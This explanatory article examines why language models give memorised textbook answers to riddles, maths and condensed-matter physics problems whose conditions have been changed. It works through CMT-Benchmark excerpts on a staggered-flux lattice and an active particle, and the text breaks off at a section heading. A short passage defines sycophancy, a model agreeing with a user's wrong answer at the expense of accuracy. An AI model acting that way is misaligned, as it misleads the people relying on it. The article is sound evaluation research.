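# When language models give the textbook answer to a problem that has been changed

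## Standard problems, altered problems and two ways to reach an answer

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from enormous collections of text that include most well-known exercises, riddles and exam questions, usually with the answers. Models therefore answer many standard problems easily. When somebody changes a condition in such a problem so that the standard answer is wrong, a model sometimes still gives that answer.

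In a puzzle from the 1970s, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and at the hospital the surgeon exclaims, "I can't operate on this boy—he's my son!" Who is the surgeon? The answer is the boy's mother, and the puzzle works because many people picture surgeons as men. In July 2025 Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, reported an experiment in which researchers rewrote the puzzle to state explicitly that the boy's father was the surgeon. Some models still gave the original answer, that the surgeon must be the mother, when the correct answer was now the father.

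### Recall and derivation

The original surgeon puzzle is a canonical problem, meaning one that appears often in textbooks, in papers or online and has a well-known answer. That answer, here "the mother", is the canonical answer. The rewritten puzzle is an altered problem, which is a canonical problem with a condition changed so that the known answer is wrong. The canonical-answer rate is the share of responses to altered problems that give the canonical answer.

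Changing a problem so that its known answer becomes wrong is harder than it looks. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote altered versions of thirty popular riddles for *The Riddle Riddle*. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. But a horse called Sunday still fits the altered text, and that answer counted as correct under the study's more lenient marking scheme.

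Their egg riddle is a clearer example. A basket holds six eggs, six people each take one, and one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. If only five people each take an egg, one remains because 6 − 5 = 1. The old explanation now contradicts the text, because the basket would hold two eggs if the fifth person had taken it with their egg inside.

A model can reach an answer by recall or by derivation. Recall means producing an answer or method from memory without checking that it applies to the problem. Derivation means working the answer out from the conditions stated in the problem, which in the egg problem involves counting the people.

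The word "method" matters, because a model can do a great deal of correct work after a bad start. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, warn that models may default to textbook approximations such as the ideal gas law without asking whether they suit the problem. That law ignores the forces between molecules and the space the molecules take up. Apply it to a dense gas and every line of algebra can be right while the result is wrong. (Theirs is a position paper, so it argues for the danger and does not measure it.)

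*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer distinction. It separates memorisation, the near-exact reproduction of a text, from what it calls comprehension, a learned association that survives rewording, and reserves the word reasoning for a search in which each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Recall covers both memorisation and comprehension, which are hard to separate in practice. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) modified 53 translation puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in part by deleting examples, and found that models gave answers they could not have derived from the modified text. The study could not determine whether those answers came from memory of the published solutions or from habits learned on widely written languages. The difference hardly matters for the egg riddle, since neither memorisation nor comprehension involves counting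 the people.

### How training favours the frequent answer

A language model's basic training task is to predict the next word of a text. The training procedure adjusts the model a little after each prediction, so if the egg riddle appears a thousand times with the same ending, a thousand adjustments make the model more likely to produce that ending. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models reproduced more of their training text word for word when the text was repeated more often, the models were larger, or the prompts were longer. Famous riddles are an extreme case. When Fascendini and colleagues gave nine recent models the first 40% of a well-known riddle about an echo, all nine continued it almost verbatim.

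Frequency also helps with tasks that look like pure calculation. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it correctly gave 622.4. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, a formula with no common use, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2, although the arithmetic is no harder. If one continuation is far more common than its rivals in the training data, the model develops a strong prior, meaning a high initial expectation of that familiar answer, which the problem's wording may fail to overturn.

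### Surface changes, number changes and condition changes

Some edits to a problem do not test for recall, as a school competition problem illustrates. Ten people sit at a round table, and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. What is the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten. Ten of those choices are three neighbours in a row, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the probability is 10/120, or 1/12.

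A surface change to a problem doesn't change its answer. If the presenters become wedding guests giving toasts, the answer is still 1/12, so a model that has only memorized "1/12" will answer correctly.

Changing a number in a problem changes the answer but not the method. With twelve people at the table, there are 220 choices and twelve runs of neighbours, so the answer is 3/55. This change exposes a model that has stored only the final answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) takes problems that a model can already solve, paraphrases each one, and separately makes a small change to one of its numbers. A model relying on memory may keep the old answer after the number changes, while a model that reasons should adapt. But a model that has stored the method and mechanically inserts the new numbers also passes this test.

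A condition change makes the known answer or method invalid. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed the table problem so that the three people present in a specific order, and asked for the probability that the first and second presenters are neighbours and the second and third are too. The three must still sit in a row, but now the second presenter must also be in the middle. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. Any of the ten people could be in the middle, and their two neighbours can present in either order, so 20 of the 720 choices qualify and the probability is 1/36. In one response, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, stated that the three must sit consecutively, treated that as the whole condition, and answered 1/12.

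Altered problems come from condition changes. An edit counts as a condition change because of its effect on the solution, which is hard to judge from the words changed. The egg riddle changes only one number, but the trick behind the old answer no longer works with the new number.

Changing a problem's conditions often changes its difficulty too. *RIDE* (2025), a study of rewritten mathematics problems, lists changed constraints alongside rewrites that add steps, and a model may fail on the added steps simply because there are more chances to make a mistake. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose condition changes that made the problems harder. An error on an altered problem may therefore come from recall or from the added difficulty. A control variant, a version of the problem used to rule out another explanation, can help distinguish the two. For example, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle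 with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) kept the logic of an altered puzzle but told it as a different story, which removed the famous wording and kept the difficulty about the same.

### Leaked questions, invented facts and agreement with the user

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) defines phantom recall as a model confidently reproducing a remembered solution that no longer fits. People easily confuse this with three better-known problems.

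Contamination occurs when test questions leak into training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of a question as contamination. Contamination is common. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) concerns a popular test in which models repair bugs in real software. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the original human-written repair or details of the problem statement word for word.

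Contamination raises scores on standard problems. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a small model on a mixture that included three copies of six entire benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on a similar amount of clean data. On an altered problem, memory of the original lowers the score because the remembered answer is now wrong. Fascendini and colleagues found that the better a model could recite a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version.

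This also means that keeping a test secret is no protection. Even if an altered problem is new and absent from all training data, the canonical problem it came from will still be in that data. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, makes the general point that memorised material closely related to a question can undermine a result just as a leaked question can.

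Invented facts, often called hallucinations, have a different source from canonical answers. *Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information* describes models answering the question "What is TASH, and what are its risks?" TASH is a heart procedure, but one model described a synthetic opioid of that name, with a risk profile and advice on reducing harm. No such drug exists, and a search would expose the mistake. A canonical answer, however, is true of a real and famous problem. The first search result for the surgeon puzzle will probably confirm that the surgeon is the mother, so checking against a reference can make the error look better supported than it is.

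Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. If a student writes "I got 1/12, is that right?" and the model agrees, the wrong answer came from the student. In the altered surgeon puzzle, the user states that the surgeon is the father, and the model contradicts this. Most cases are easy to sort by checking whether the wrong answer appears in the prompt. Riddles are a little harder to sort because many end with "How is this possible?", which hints that something odd needs explaining. A model that looks for a trick may be responding to that hint as well as recalling the riddle.

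### Benchmark scores and repeated attempts

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an answer key, the reference answers used to mark responses. On an unaltered canonical problem, the answer key gives the canonical answer, so recall and derivation earn the same mark. If two models both score 90% on a set of famous puzzles, one by working them out and the other by remembering them, the score does not distinguish them. On altered versions of equal difficulty, the first should stay near 90%, while the second could fall to almost nothing. Nwadike and colleagues draw the related conclusion that accuracy on final answers reveals too little about how a model reached them, and they want evaluators to examine the written reasoning as well.

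Wrong answers on altered problems have several causes, so the score still needs careful interpretation. Huang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the altered table problem twenty times, and it answered correctly in half of the trials. They attributed 30% of the mistakes, about three of the twenty responses, to the model reverting to the original condition. Counting the whole 50% error rate as recall would overstate recall more than threefold.

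Those twenty trials also show that one model can get the same problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so researchers report how many attempts they allowed. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a given problem, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

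$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For the altered table problem, $p$ was about one half, so at least one of five attempts succeeds about 97% of the time, and at least one of ten almost always does. A table of pass@10 results would list this problem as solved, though a person who asks once has about an even chance of getting a wrong answer.

Both numbers are useful for diagnosis. A low pass@5 suggests that the model lacks the ability or at least rarely manages to use it. When Malek and colleagues had GPT-4o count six different words in passages of 150 words or more, its pass@5 was 30%, so on most passages all five attempts were wrong. A low pass@1 with a high pass@k suggests that the model can do the derivation but often doesn't. That inference is safe only when lucky guesses are unlikely, since a model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no puzzle also has a pass@5 of 97%.

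## An electron on a square lattice with alternating magnetic flux

In the textbook problem, an electron in a crystal moves on a plain square grid, and the answer is a formula for its energy. In the altered problem, a magnetic field points up through one square of the grid and down through the next, which changes the formula. In *CMT-Benchmark*, Pan, Berg and colleagues (2025) published excerpts from four models' attempts at the altered problem and concluded that the familiar formula had probably misled one of them.

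### The benchmark and its scores

CMT stands for condensed matter theory, the branch of physics that explains how the particles in a material behave together. A panel of researchers wrote the benchmark's 50 original problems at a level they would expect a strong graduate student to manage. They could try each draft on four models and make it harder until the models failed, which affects how far the scores generalise. A program compares only the final answer in each response with the answer key and gives no partial credit, so the scores don't show whether a model recalled an answer or derived it. The excerpts in the paper's appendix are more useful for that.

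Pan and colleagues tested 17 models in a paper presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. GPT-5 did best, solving 30% of the problems with one attempt at each, and the average across all 17 models was 11.4%. There were 18 problems that no model solved.

Those scores are now history. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, the February 2026 announcement of a model of that name, gives it 50.5%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, a product page, lists 41.0% for GPT-5.2 and 17.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) describes all of these figures as pass@8, with Gemini judging the answers, so they are not comparable with GPT-5's 30%. (Also, 50.5% of 50 problems is 25.25 problems, so Google must have averaged over several runs in some way.)

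In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 50 of the benchmark's problems, and 30 had a defective question or reference answer. They repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model that could use software tools in this test, averaged 61.0% over four attempts on the original problems and 87.2% on the corrected set. Anthropic's Fable 5's score rose from 53.5% to 85.2%. GPT-5 and the other 2025 models faced the same defective questions, so their low scores partly reflect the benchmark's errors.

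GPT-5.6-Sol solved 48 of the 49 remaining problems at least once in four attempts, and the one it missed concerns superconductivity. So a model from 2026 can solve the magnetic flux problem, unless that was the one the experts dropped. The four attempts below show how older models failed.

### Hopping, dispersion and the Fermi surface

A crystal can be modelled as a flat grid of atoms. The University of Pisa's *Tight binding*, a chapter of lecture notes, starts from electron states that are each localised on one atom. An electron can hop to a neighbouring atom, with hopping strength $t_1$ horizontally and $t_2$ vertically. A larger value means the electron moves more easily.

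Quantum mechanics assigns each site an amplitude, a complex number whose squared size is the probability of finding the electron there. A complex number also has an angle, called its phase. The number $e^{i\alpha}$ has size 1 and phase $\alpha$, so multiplying an amplitude by it adds $\alpha$ to the amplitude's phase without changing its size.

If $\phi_{n,m}$ is the amplitude in column $n$ and row $m$, the electron's energy $E$ satisfies

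$$E\,\phi_{n,m}=-t_1(\phi_{n-1,m}+\phi_{n+1,m})-t_2(\phi_{n,m-1}+\phi_{n,m+1}).$$

This equation sets the energy of an electron on an isolated atom to zero. It appears in TU Delft's *Band structures in higher dimensions solutions*, the worked answers to a university exercise, so the plain grid is a canonical problem in the sense that students get it as homework.

Every site on the plain grid has the same surroundings. The solutions are therefore waves with the same size everywhere, whose phase advances by $k_x$ with each step to the right and by $k_y$ with each step up. The right-hand neighbour's amplitude is $e^{ik_x}$ times the site's own, and the left-hand neighbour's is $e^{-ik_x}$ times it. Substituting these into the equation and dividing by $\phi_{n,m}$ gives

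$$E=-t_1(e^{ik_x}+e^{-ik_x})-t_2(e^{ik_y}+e^{-ik_y})=-2t_1\cos k_x-2t_2\cos k_y.$$

This is the canonical answer. A formula for energy in terms of momentum, here the pair $(k_x,k_y)$, is called a dispersion relation. Each momentum component runs from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, because adding a full turn to the phase changes nothing. With $t_1=t_2=1$, the lowest energy is $-4$, at momentum $(0,0)$.

Electrons fill the lowest-energy states first. The Fermi surface is the boundary between filled and empty momenta, and on a flat grid it is usually a curve. A few electrons fill a small region around $(0,0)$, and the Fermi surface is a loop around it. When electrons fill exactly half the states, the boundary lies at zero energy. For equal hopping strengths, it satisfies $\cos k_x=-\cos k_y$ and forms a square with corners at $(\pm\pi,0)$ and $(0,\pm\pi)$. *Programmable digital quantum simulation of 2D Fermi-Hubbard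 dynamics using 72 superconducting qubits* (2025) gives the same square.

The benchmark problem asks how many connected components, or separate pieces, the Fermi surface has once the magnetic flux is present.

### Deriving the energy with alternating flux

The alteration affects only the vertical hops. Call a site even or odd according to whether $n+m$ is even or odd, like the two colours of a chessboard. An upward hop from an even site has the usual amplitude, $-t_2$. An upward hop from an odd site has amplitude $-t_2e^{i\theta}$, which shifts the phase by $\theta$. A downward hop has the opposite phase to the upward hop it reverses.

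An electron that goes once around a single square, anticlockwise from the lower left corner, picks up a phase that depends on whether that corner is even or odd. If the corner is even, the upward hop on the right starts from an odd site and contributes $\theta$, while the downward hop on the left contributes nothing, so the total is $\theta$. If the corner is odd, the upward hop contributes nothing and the downward hop contributes $-\theta$, so the total is $-\theta$. A magnetic field through a square has the same effect on an electron that circles it, so the phases describe a flux that alternates in sign from each square to the next, called a staggered flux. The phase on any single hop is partly a matter of convention, since redefining the amplitudes can move phases between hops, but no redefinition changes the total around a square.

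The single wave from the plain grid no longer works because it requires every site to have the same surroundings. Now one step to the right or upwards leads from an even site to an odd one, where the hops have different phases. The pattern repeats only after a diagonal step or two straight ones, so the unit cell, the smallest block whose copies make up the whole lattice, has two sites instead of one. The wave needs two amplitudes, $a$ on the even sites and $b$ on the odd ones, each multiplied by the usual phase $e^{i(k_xn+k_ym)}$.

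All four neighbours of an even site are odd. An electron can reach the even site:

- from the left or the right, with amplitude $-t_1$ each;
- from below, by an upward hop from an odd site, with amplitude $-t_2e^{i\theta}$;
- from above, by reversing an upward hop from the even site, with amplitude $-t_2$.

Adding these contributions gives $Ea=hb$, where

$$h=-2t_1\cos k_x-t_2\left(e^{ik_y}+e^{i\theta}e^{-ik_y}\right).$$

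The same argument for an odd site gives $Eb=h^*a$, where $h^*$ is $h$ with its phase reversed. In matrix form,

$$E\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&h\\h^*&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros on the diagonal record that no hop joins two even sites or two odd ones. Combining the two equations gives $E^2=|h|^2$, so the energy is plus or minus the size of $h$. To find that size, take a factor $e^{i\theta/2}$ out of the bracket:

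$$h=-2\left[t_1\cos k_x+t_2e^{i\theta/2}\cos\left(k_y-\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right)\right].$$

For real numbers $x$ and $y$, the squared size of $x+e^{i\alpha}y$ is $x^2+y^2+2xy\cos\alpha$. Hence

$$E=\pm2\sqrt{t_1^2\cos^2k_x+t_2^2\cos^2\left(k_y-\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right)+2t_1t_2\cos\tfrac{\theta}{2}\cos k_x\cos\left(k_y-\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right)}.$$

Setting $\theta=0$ should bring back the plain grid. The expression under the root becomes $(t_1\cos k_x+t_2\cos k_y)^2$, so the energies are $\pm2(t_1\cos k_x+t_2\cos k_y)$. The minus sign gives the canonical formula, and the plus sign gives the same formula at the momentum $(k_x+\pi,k_y+\pi)$. In the two-site description, that momentum is equivalent to $(k_x,k_y)$ because the extra phase only changes the sign of $b$. There are two energies at each momentum and half as many momenta, so the number of states is unchanged.

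The formula also agrees with published results at $\theta=\pi$, where $\cos(\theta/2)$ is zero and the last term vanishes. With $t_1=t_2=1$, it then matches the formula in *Programmable digital quantum simulation of 2D Fermi-Hubbard dynamics using 72 superconducting qubits*, apart from a shift of $k_y$ that comes from the choice of where to put the phases.

### What the flux changes

Take $t_1=t_2=1$ and $\theta=\pi/3$. The energy is lowest when both cosines equal 1, at $k_x=0$ and $k_y=\pi/6$. Its value there is

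$$-2\sqrt{2+2\cos(\pi/6)}\approx-3.86.$$

The canonical formula gives a minimum energy of $-4$ at $(0,0)$, but the true energy there is about $-3.61$. Changing the convention can move the minimum without changing its value.

The change at zero energy is much larger. The energy is zero only where $h$ is zero, which requires $\cos k_x$ and $e^{i\theta/2}\cos(k_y-\theta/2)$ to cancel. The first term is real, but the factor $e^{i\theta/2}$ in the second is not real when $\theta$ is between 0 and $2\pi$, so the terms cancel only if both cosines are zero. The flux therefore reduces the Fermi surface from a closed square to isolated points, at $k_x=\pm\pi/2$ and $k_y=2\pi/3$ or $-\pi/3$. There are four of these points over the full range of momenta, or two if repeated momenta are counted once. They are called Dirac points, and near each one the energy rises and falls in the shape of a cone. *Mott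 insulating states of the anisotropic SU(4) Dirac fermions* (2019) describes the same change, from a normal Fermi surface at zero flux to two Dirac points at $\theta=\pi$.

But the answer to the benchmark problem also depends on how many electrons there are. Slightly below zero energy, the Fermi surface with flux consists of two small loops, one around each Dirac point, while the canonical formula gives one large loop. *Staggered Flux State in Two-Dimensional Hubbard Models* (2016) likewise finds that removing some electrons from the half-filled lattice leaves a Fermi surface made of slices through the Dirac cones. Below about $-1.04$, both formulas give a single loop, so at an energy of $-3$, for example, a model that ignored the flux would still count the loops correctly.

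So in terms of the final count, the flux is a condition change for some numbers of electrons and only a surface change for others. Pan and colleagues do not state the number of electrons in their account of the problem, so it may not be possible to tell from the final count alone which formula a model used.

### Four attempts at the altered problem

Pan and colleagues report that no model they tried wrote down the correct matrix. They print excerpts from the answers of three Google models and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table compares the energies implied by each excerpt with those derived above, again for $t_1=t_2=1$ and $\theta=\pi/3$.

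| | Energy at $(0,0)$ | Lowest energy |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation above | $-3.61$ | $-3.86$ at $(0,\pi/6)$ |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $-4$ | $-4$ at $(0,0)$ |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $-3.73$ | $-4$ at $(0,\pi/6)$ |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $-3.61$ | $-3.86$ at $(0,-\pi/6)$ |
| GPT-4o | two complex values | none |

Gemini 2.0 Flash is the model that appears to have recalled the textbook answer. It chose a unit cell with two sites and listed their neighbours incorrectly. It then set $t_1=t_2=1$ and $\theta=\pi/3$, and immediately gave the dispersion as $E=-2\cos k_x-2\cos k_y$, which does not depend on $\theta$. Pan and colleagues write that this "suggests the more familiar results misled it".

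Gemini 2.5 Flash got further. It recognised that the vertical hops follow a checkerboard pattern, and even remarked that they depend on the column as well as the row. Then it turned to what it called a common approach for staggered flux and chose a unit cell of two sites, one above the other, that repeats with every single step to the right. On the real lattice a step to the right swaps even and odd. In the model's version the phase of a vertical hop depends only on the row, so the upward hop on the right of each square and the downward hop on the left have opposite phases, and the total around the square is zero. The flux has disappeared. Solving its matrix gives

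$$E=-2t_1\cos k_x\pm2t_2\left|\cos\left(k_y-\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right)\right|,$$

which is the canonical dispersion with $k_y$ shifted by $\theta/2$.

This result is awkward for anyone who wants to detect recall from answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash arrived at the energies of the canonical problem, yet its response contains a two-site matrix with $\theta$ in it and an identifiable mistake about which sites are neighbours. A marker who saw only the resulting energies could easily count it as recall. (The "common approach" may itself be a remembered method that the model misapplied, which would make it recall of a different kind.)

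GPT-4o made the more basic error of leaving the site coordinates in its energy formula. They should disappear when the problem is rewritten in terms of momentum instead of position. As a result, the formula gives one energy on even sites and another on odd sites, and for $\theta=\pi/3$ both are complex numbers, although an energy must be real. Separately, when $\theta=0$, half of the vertical hops vanish instead of returning to normal. The formula resembles the canonical one, with an extra factor before $\cos k_y$. GPT-4o may have started from the familiar result and tried to adapt it, but the excerpt isn't enough to tell.

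### Gemini 2.5 Pro's matrix appears to be right

Pan and colleagues also count Gemini 2.5 Pro among the failures, saying that it tried to build the right kind of matrix but did not identify the correct terms. Its off-diagonal term was

$$h_{\text{Pro}}=-2t_1\cos k_x-t_2\left(e^{ik_y}+e^{-i(k_y+\theta)}\right).$$

Taking out a factor $e^{-i\theta/2}$ turns this into

$$h_{\text{Pro}}=-2\left[t_1\cos k_x+t_2e^{-i\theta/2}\cos\left(k_y+\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right)\right].$$

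Its magnitude equals that of $h$ in the derivation above with $k_y$ replaced by $-k_y$, so the energies are a mirror image of the derived ones.

The difference comes from a convention. Gemini 2.5 Pro added up the hops that leave an even site, using phase factors that reverse the sign of the momentum, while the derivation above adds up the hops that arrive. Equivalently, the derivation gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's term exactly if one attaches the phase $\theta$ to the downward hop instead of the upward one. Changing the convention mirrors the Fermi surface, which leaves the number of pieces the same.

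The paper gives one specific example of what went wrong. It says that the hop from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ should appear off the diagonal as $t_1e^{ik_x}$, and that no model produced this correctly. But Gemini 2.5 Pro includes that hop in its off-diagonal term, with amplitude $-t_1$ and phase factor $e^{ik_x}$. Only the minus sign differs, and reversing the sign of every hop turns $h$ into $-h$ without changing the energies $\pm|h|$.

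If Gemini 2.5 Pro's final answer was wrong, the mistake probably came later. Counting the pieces of a Fermi surface requires picturing or plotting the curves of equal energy, and Pan and colleagues note that models sometimes got this wrong in similar problems. The answer key could also be wrong, since Ansari and colleagues found many defects in the benchmark, though they do not say whether this problem was one of them. Either way, the derivation in the excerpt is correct up to the matrix and shows no sign that the model used the canonical formula instead.

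### How far one excerpt supports a diagnosis of recall

The case that Gemini 2.0 Flash, the remaining model, recalled its formula is fairly good. The formula is identical to the textbook one, appears without any intermediate steps, and ignores the angle that the model had set in the previous line. The model could have set the angle and still recalled the formula without checking whether it applied.

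Another possible explanation is the muddled list of neighbours. Gemini 2.0 Flash described the upward hops from its first and second sites as both satisfying the condition that $n_x+n_y$ is even, but the sum must be odd for one of them. If both were even, neither hop would carry the phase, and the canonical formula would follow correctly from the model's own premises. I think this is less likely than recall because the model jumps abruptly to the formula, but the excerpt is compatible with both.

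Even if Gemini 2.0 Flash's formula came from memory, recall may not have caused the failure. Its derivation was already going wrong when the familiar formula appeared, and a model that had never seen that formula would probably have given some other wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's repeated attempts at the altered table problem showed that it could do the derivation, but there is no comparable evidence for Gemini. Pan and colleagues' general explanation for the failures on the lattice problem is consistent with this. They think the models could not visualise which sites are neighbours and were unfamiliar with the staggered-flux lattice.

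Supplying the missing step would help to separate these explanations. The prompt could list the four neighbours of an even site and the phase of each hop, so that the model only had to add them up. If Gemini 2.0 Flash still wrote the canonical formula in most of twenty attempts, a strong prior would be the likely cause. Its earlier errors came from the geometry if it now got the matrix right.

The flux problem has one printed attempt from each of four models, and one of those responses is probably recall. Four responses are too few to estimate how often models give the canonical answer. The benchmark's other case studies are better evidence, because in some of them several models replace the stated problem with the same more familiar one.

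## Many-particle physics problems answered as their textbook versions

Another problem in CMT-Benchmark concerns a self-propelled particle. Pan and colleagues print or summarise answers from the same four models, from 2024 and 2025. All four made the mistake of applying a rule that holds for most self-propelled particles without checking whether it held for this one.

### A particle that the landscape steers but does not push

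Physicists call a particle active if it uses energy to move itself, as a swimming bacterium does. In the standard model, called the active Brownian particle, the particle swims at a constant speed $v_0$ in the direction it faces, and random kicks gradually turn it. Physicists often add a potential $V(\mathbf{x})$, which pushes the particle toward lower $V$ as it swims.

The benchmark's version has a landscape that never pushes the particle. It only turns the particle to face downhill. The position $\mathbf{x}$ and the heading angle $\theta$ change according to

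$$\dot{\mathbf{x}}=v_0\mathbf{u},\qquad \dot\theta=-\frac{v_0}{T}\,\nabla V\cdot\mathbf{u}_\perp+\chi(t).$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of the heading, $\mathbf{u}_\perp$ is the same arrow turned 90° to the left, $\nabla V$ points uphill, $\chi$ is random noise and $T$ is a positive constant that acts as a temperature. If the hill is on the particle's left, $\nabla V\cdot\mathbf{u}_\perp$ is positive, so $\theta$ falls and the particle turns right, away from the hill.

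The question is whether this particle violates the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which connects two kinds of measurement. In the first, you leave a system alone and record how a quantity $\phi$ fluctuates. The autocorrelation $C(s)=\langle\phi(t)\phi(t+s)\rangle$ is the average product of two readings taken a time $s$ apart. In the second, you disturb the system slightly and record the response $R(s)$, the change in the average of $\phi$ a time $s$ later. The theorem gives the response in terms of the fluctuations, so you can watch a grain of pollen jitter in water and predict how easily it will drift when pulled.

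The theorem is usually presented for systems in thermal equilibrium. Such a system has a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of finding the particle at $\mathbf{x}$ is proportional to $e^{-V(\mathbf{x})/T}$, and detailed balance, which means that every change happens as often as its reverse. *Lectures on non-equilibrium active systems* (2019) follows the textbook route, in which detailed balance makes the Boltzmann distribution stationary, and lists the fluctuation-dissipation theorem among the equilibrium theorems. A system without detailed balance doesn't necessarily violate the theorem, although a student who learns it this way could easily conclude that it must.

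### Why the theorem still holds

Imagine a large number of these particles, spread over the landscape with density $\rho\propto e^{-V/T}$ and with all headings equally common. Swimming changes the density at a given position and heading at the rate

$$-v_0\,\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla\rho=\frac{v_0}{T}(\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla V)\,\rho.$$

For particles that face uphill this is positive, because the ones arriving come from lower ground, where there are more of them. But the landscape also turns particles away from the uphill direction. Turning changes the density at the rate

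$$\frac{v_0}{T}\,\rho\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}(\nabla V\cdot\mathbf{u}_\perp)=-\frac{v_0}{T}(\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla V)\,\rho,$$

since turning $\mathbf{u}_\perp$ left by another 90° gives $-\mathbf{u}$. The two rates cancel everywhere. The random kicks have no effect on headings that are already evenly spread, so the Boltzmann distribution is stationary.

Now disturb the system by changing the potential from $V$ to $V+h\phi$, where $h$ is small. The new landscape also acts only by steering, so the same calculation applies and the particles settle into the distribution $e^{-(V+h\phi)/T}$. Wait for that to happen and then switch the disturbance off. To first order in $h$, the distribution at that moment is the undisturbed one multiplied by $1-\frac{h}{T}(\phi-\langle\phi\rangle)$. The particles then follow the undisturbed dynamics, and after a time $s$ the average of $\phi$ is

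$$\langle\phi\rangle-\frac{h}{T}\left[C(s)-\langle\phi\rangle^2\right].$$

The same average is also $\langle\phi\rangle$ plus the responses to the disturbance at every moment before the switch-off, which add up to $h\int_s^\infty R(r)\,dr$. Setting the two expressions equal and differentiating with respect to $s$ gives

$$R(s)=\frac{1}{T}\frac{dC}{ds},$$

which is the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. (Many textbooks have a minus sign here because they define the disturbance as $V-h\phi$.)

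This argument assumes a Boltzmann distribution both with and without the disturbance, but it doesn't assume detailed balance. Pan and colleagues mention only the undisturbed distribution when they explain their answer, which isn't quite enough. Suppose a constant force drives a particle around a flat circular track. The particle spends equal time everywhere, which is the Boltzmann distribution for a flat landscape. But if a small bump is added to the track, the driven particle no longer settles into the Boltzmann distribution for the new landscape, and the theorem fails. The benchmark's particle has a Boltzmann distribution in both cases, so the answer key is right that there is no violation.

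### What the four models wrote about the active particle

Gemini 2.0 Flash identified the system as an active Brownian particle and concluded that the theorem fails because such particles consume energy and are therefore out of equilibrium. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the same conclusion from broken detailed balance and a positive rate of entropy production, which measures how irreversible a process is. According to Pan and colleagues' summary, GPT-4o did look at the equations but asserted that the stationary distribution was not Boltzmann.

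Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly wrote that the stationary distribution of an active Brownian particle is "generally not the Boltzmann distribution". Because "generally" allows exceptions, the model should have checked this case, but it immediately called the system "unequivocally out of thermal equilibrium".

The rule deserves its popularity. *Active processes in one dimension* (2018) works out the case of an ordinary active particle in a trap of stiffness $\kappa$, where the particle swims at speed $c$ and reverses direction at rate $a$. If the particle had a Boltzmann distribution, $\kappa\langle x^2\rangle$ would equal the temperature $T$. Instead,

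$$\kappa\langle x^2\rangle=T+\frac{c^2}{\kappa+2a}.$$

With $T=c=1$ and $a=1/2$, a trap of stiffness 1 gives an effective temperature of 1.5, and a trap of stiffness 3 gives 1.25. No single temperature fits both traps, so the Boltzmann form fails for the ordinary particle. The benchmark problem changes the part of the model that causes this failure.

The key marks the multiple-choice option "No, because the dynamics is time-reversible" as wrong, but whether it is wrong depends on what the particle's heading represents. If the heading is simply the direction of motion, it reverses when a film of the particle is played backwards. The particle retraces its path at the same speed, and a path that bends downhill in one direction also bends downhill in the other, so the backward film is statistically indistinguishable from a forward one. *Fluctuation-Dissipation Relations in the absence of Detailed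 Balance* (2020) gives the general criterion for reversibility, that a steady state must have no irreversible fluxes, and for variables that change sign when time reverses, this particle satisfies it. If the heading instead belongs to the particle's body, like the head of a bacterium, the backward film shows it swimming tail first, and the process is irreversible. The question therefore arguably has two correct options, but both begin with "No", so all four models were wrong either way when they said yes.

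The case for recall is strong here. None of the printed excerpts substitutes the Boltzmann distribution into the equations of motion, which takes two lines, and every step in them would also apply to the canonical problem. That all four models failed is weaker evidence than it looks, because the problem writers could revise their drafts until these same models failed, but that selection doesn't explain why they all gave the same textbook rule.

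As with the flux problem, GPT-5.6-Sol has probably since solved this problem in Ansari and colleagues' corrected version of the benchmark.

### Symmetries that belong to the standard problem

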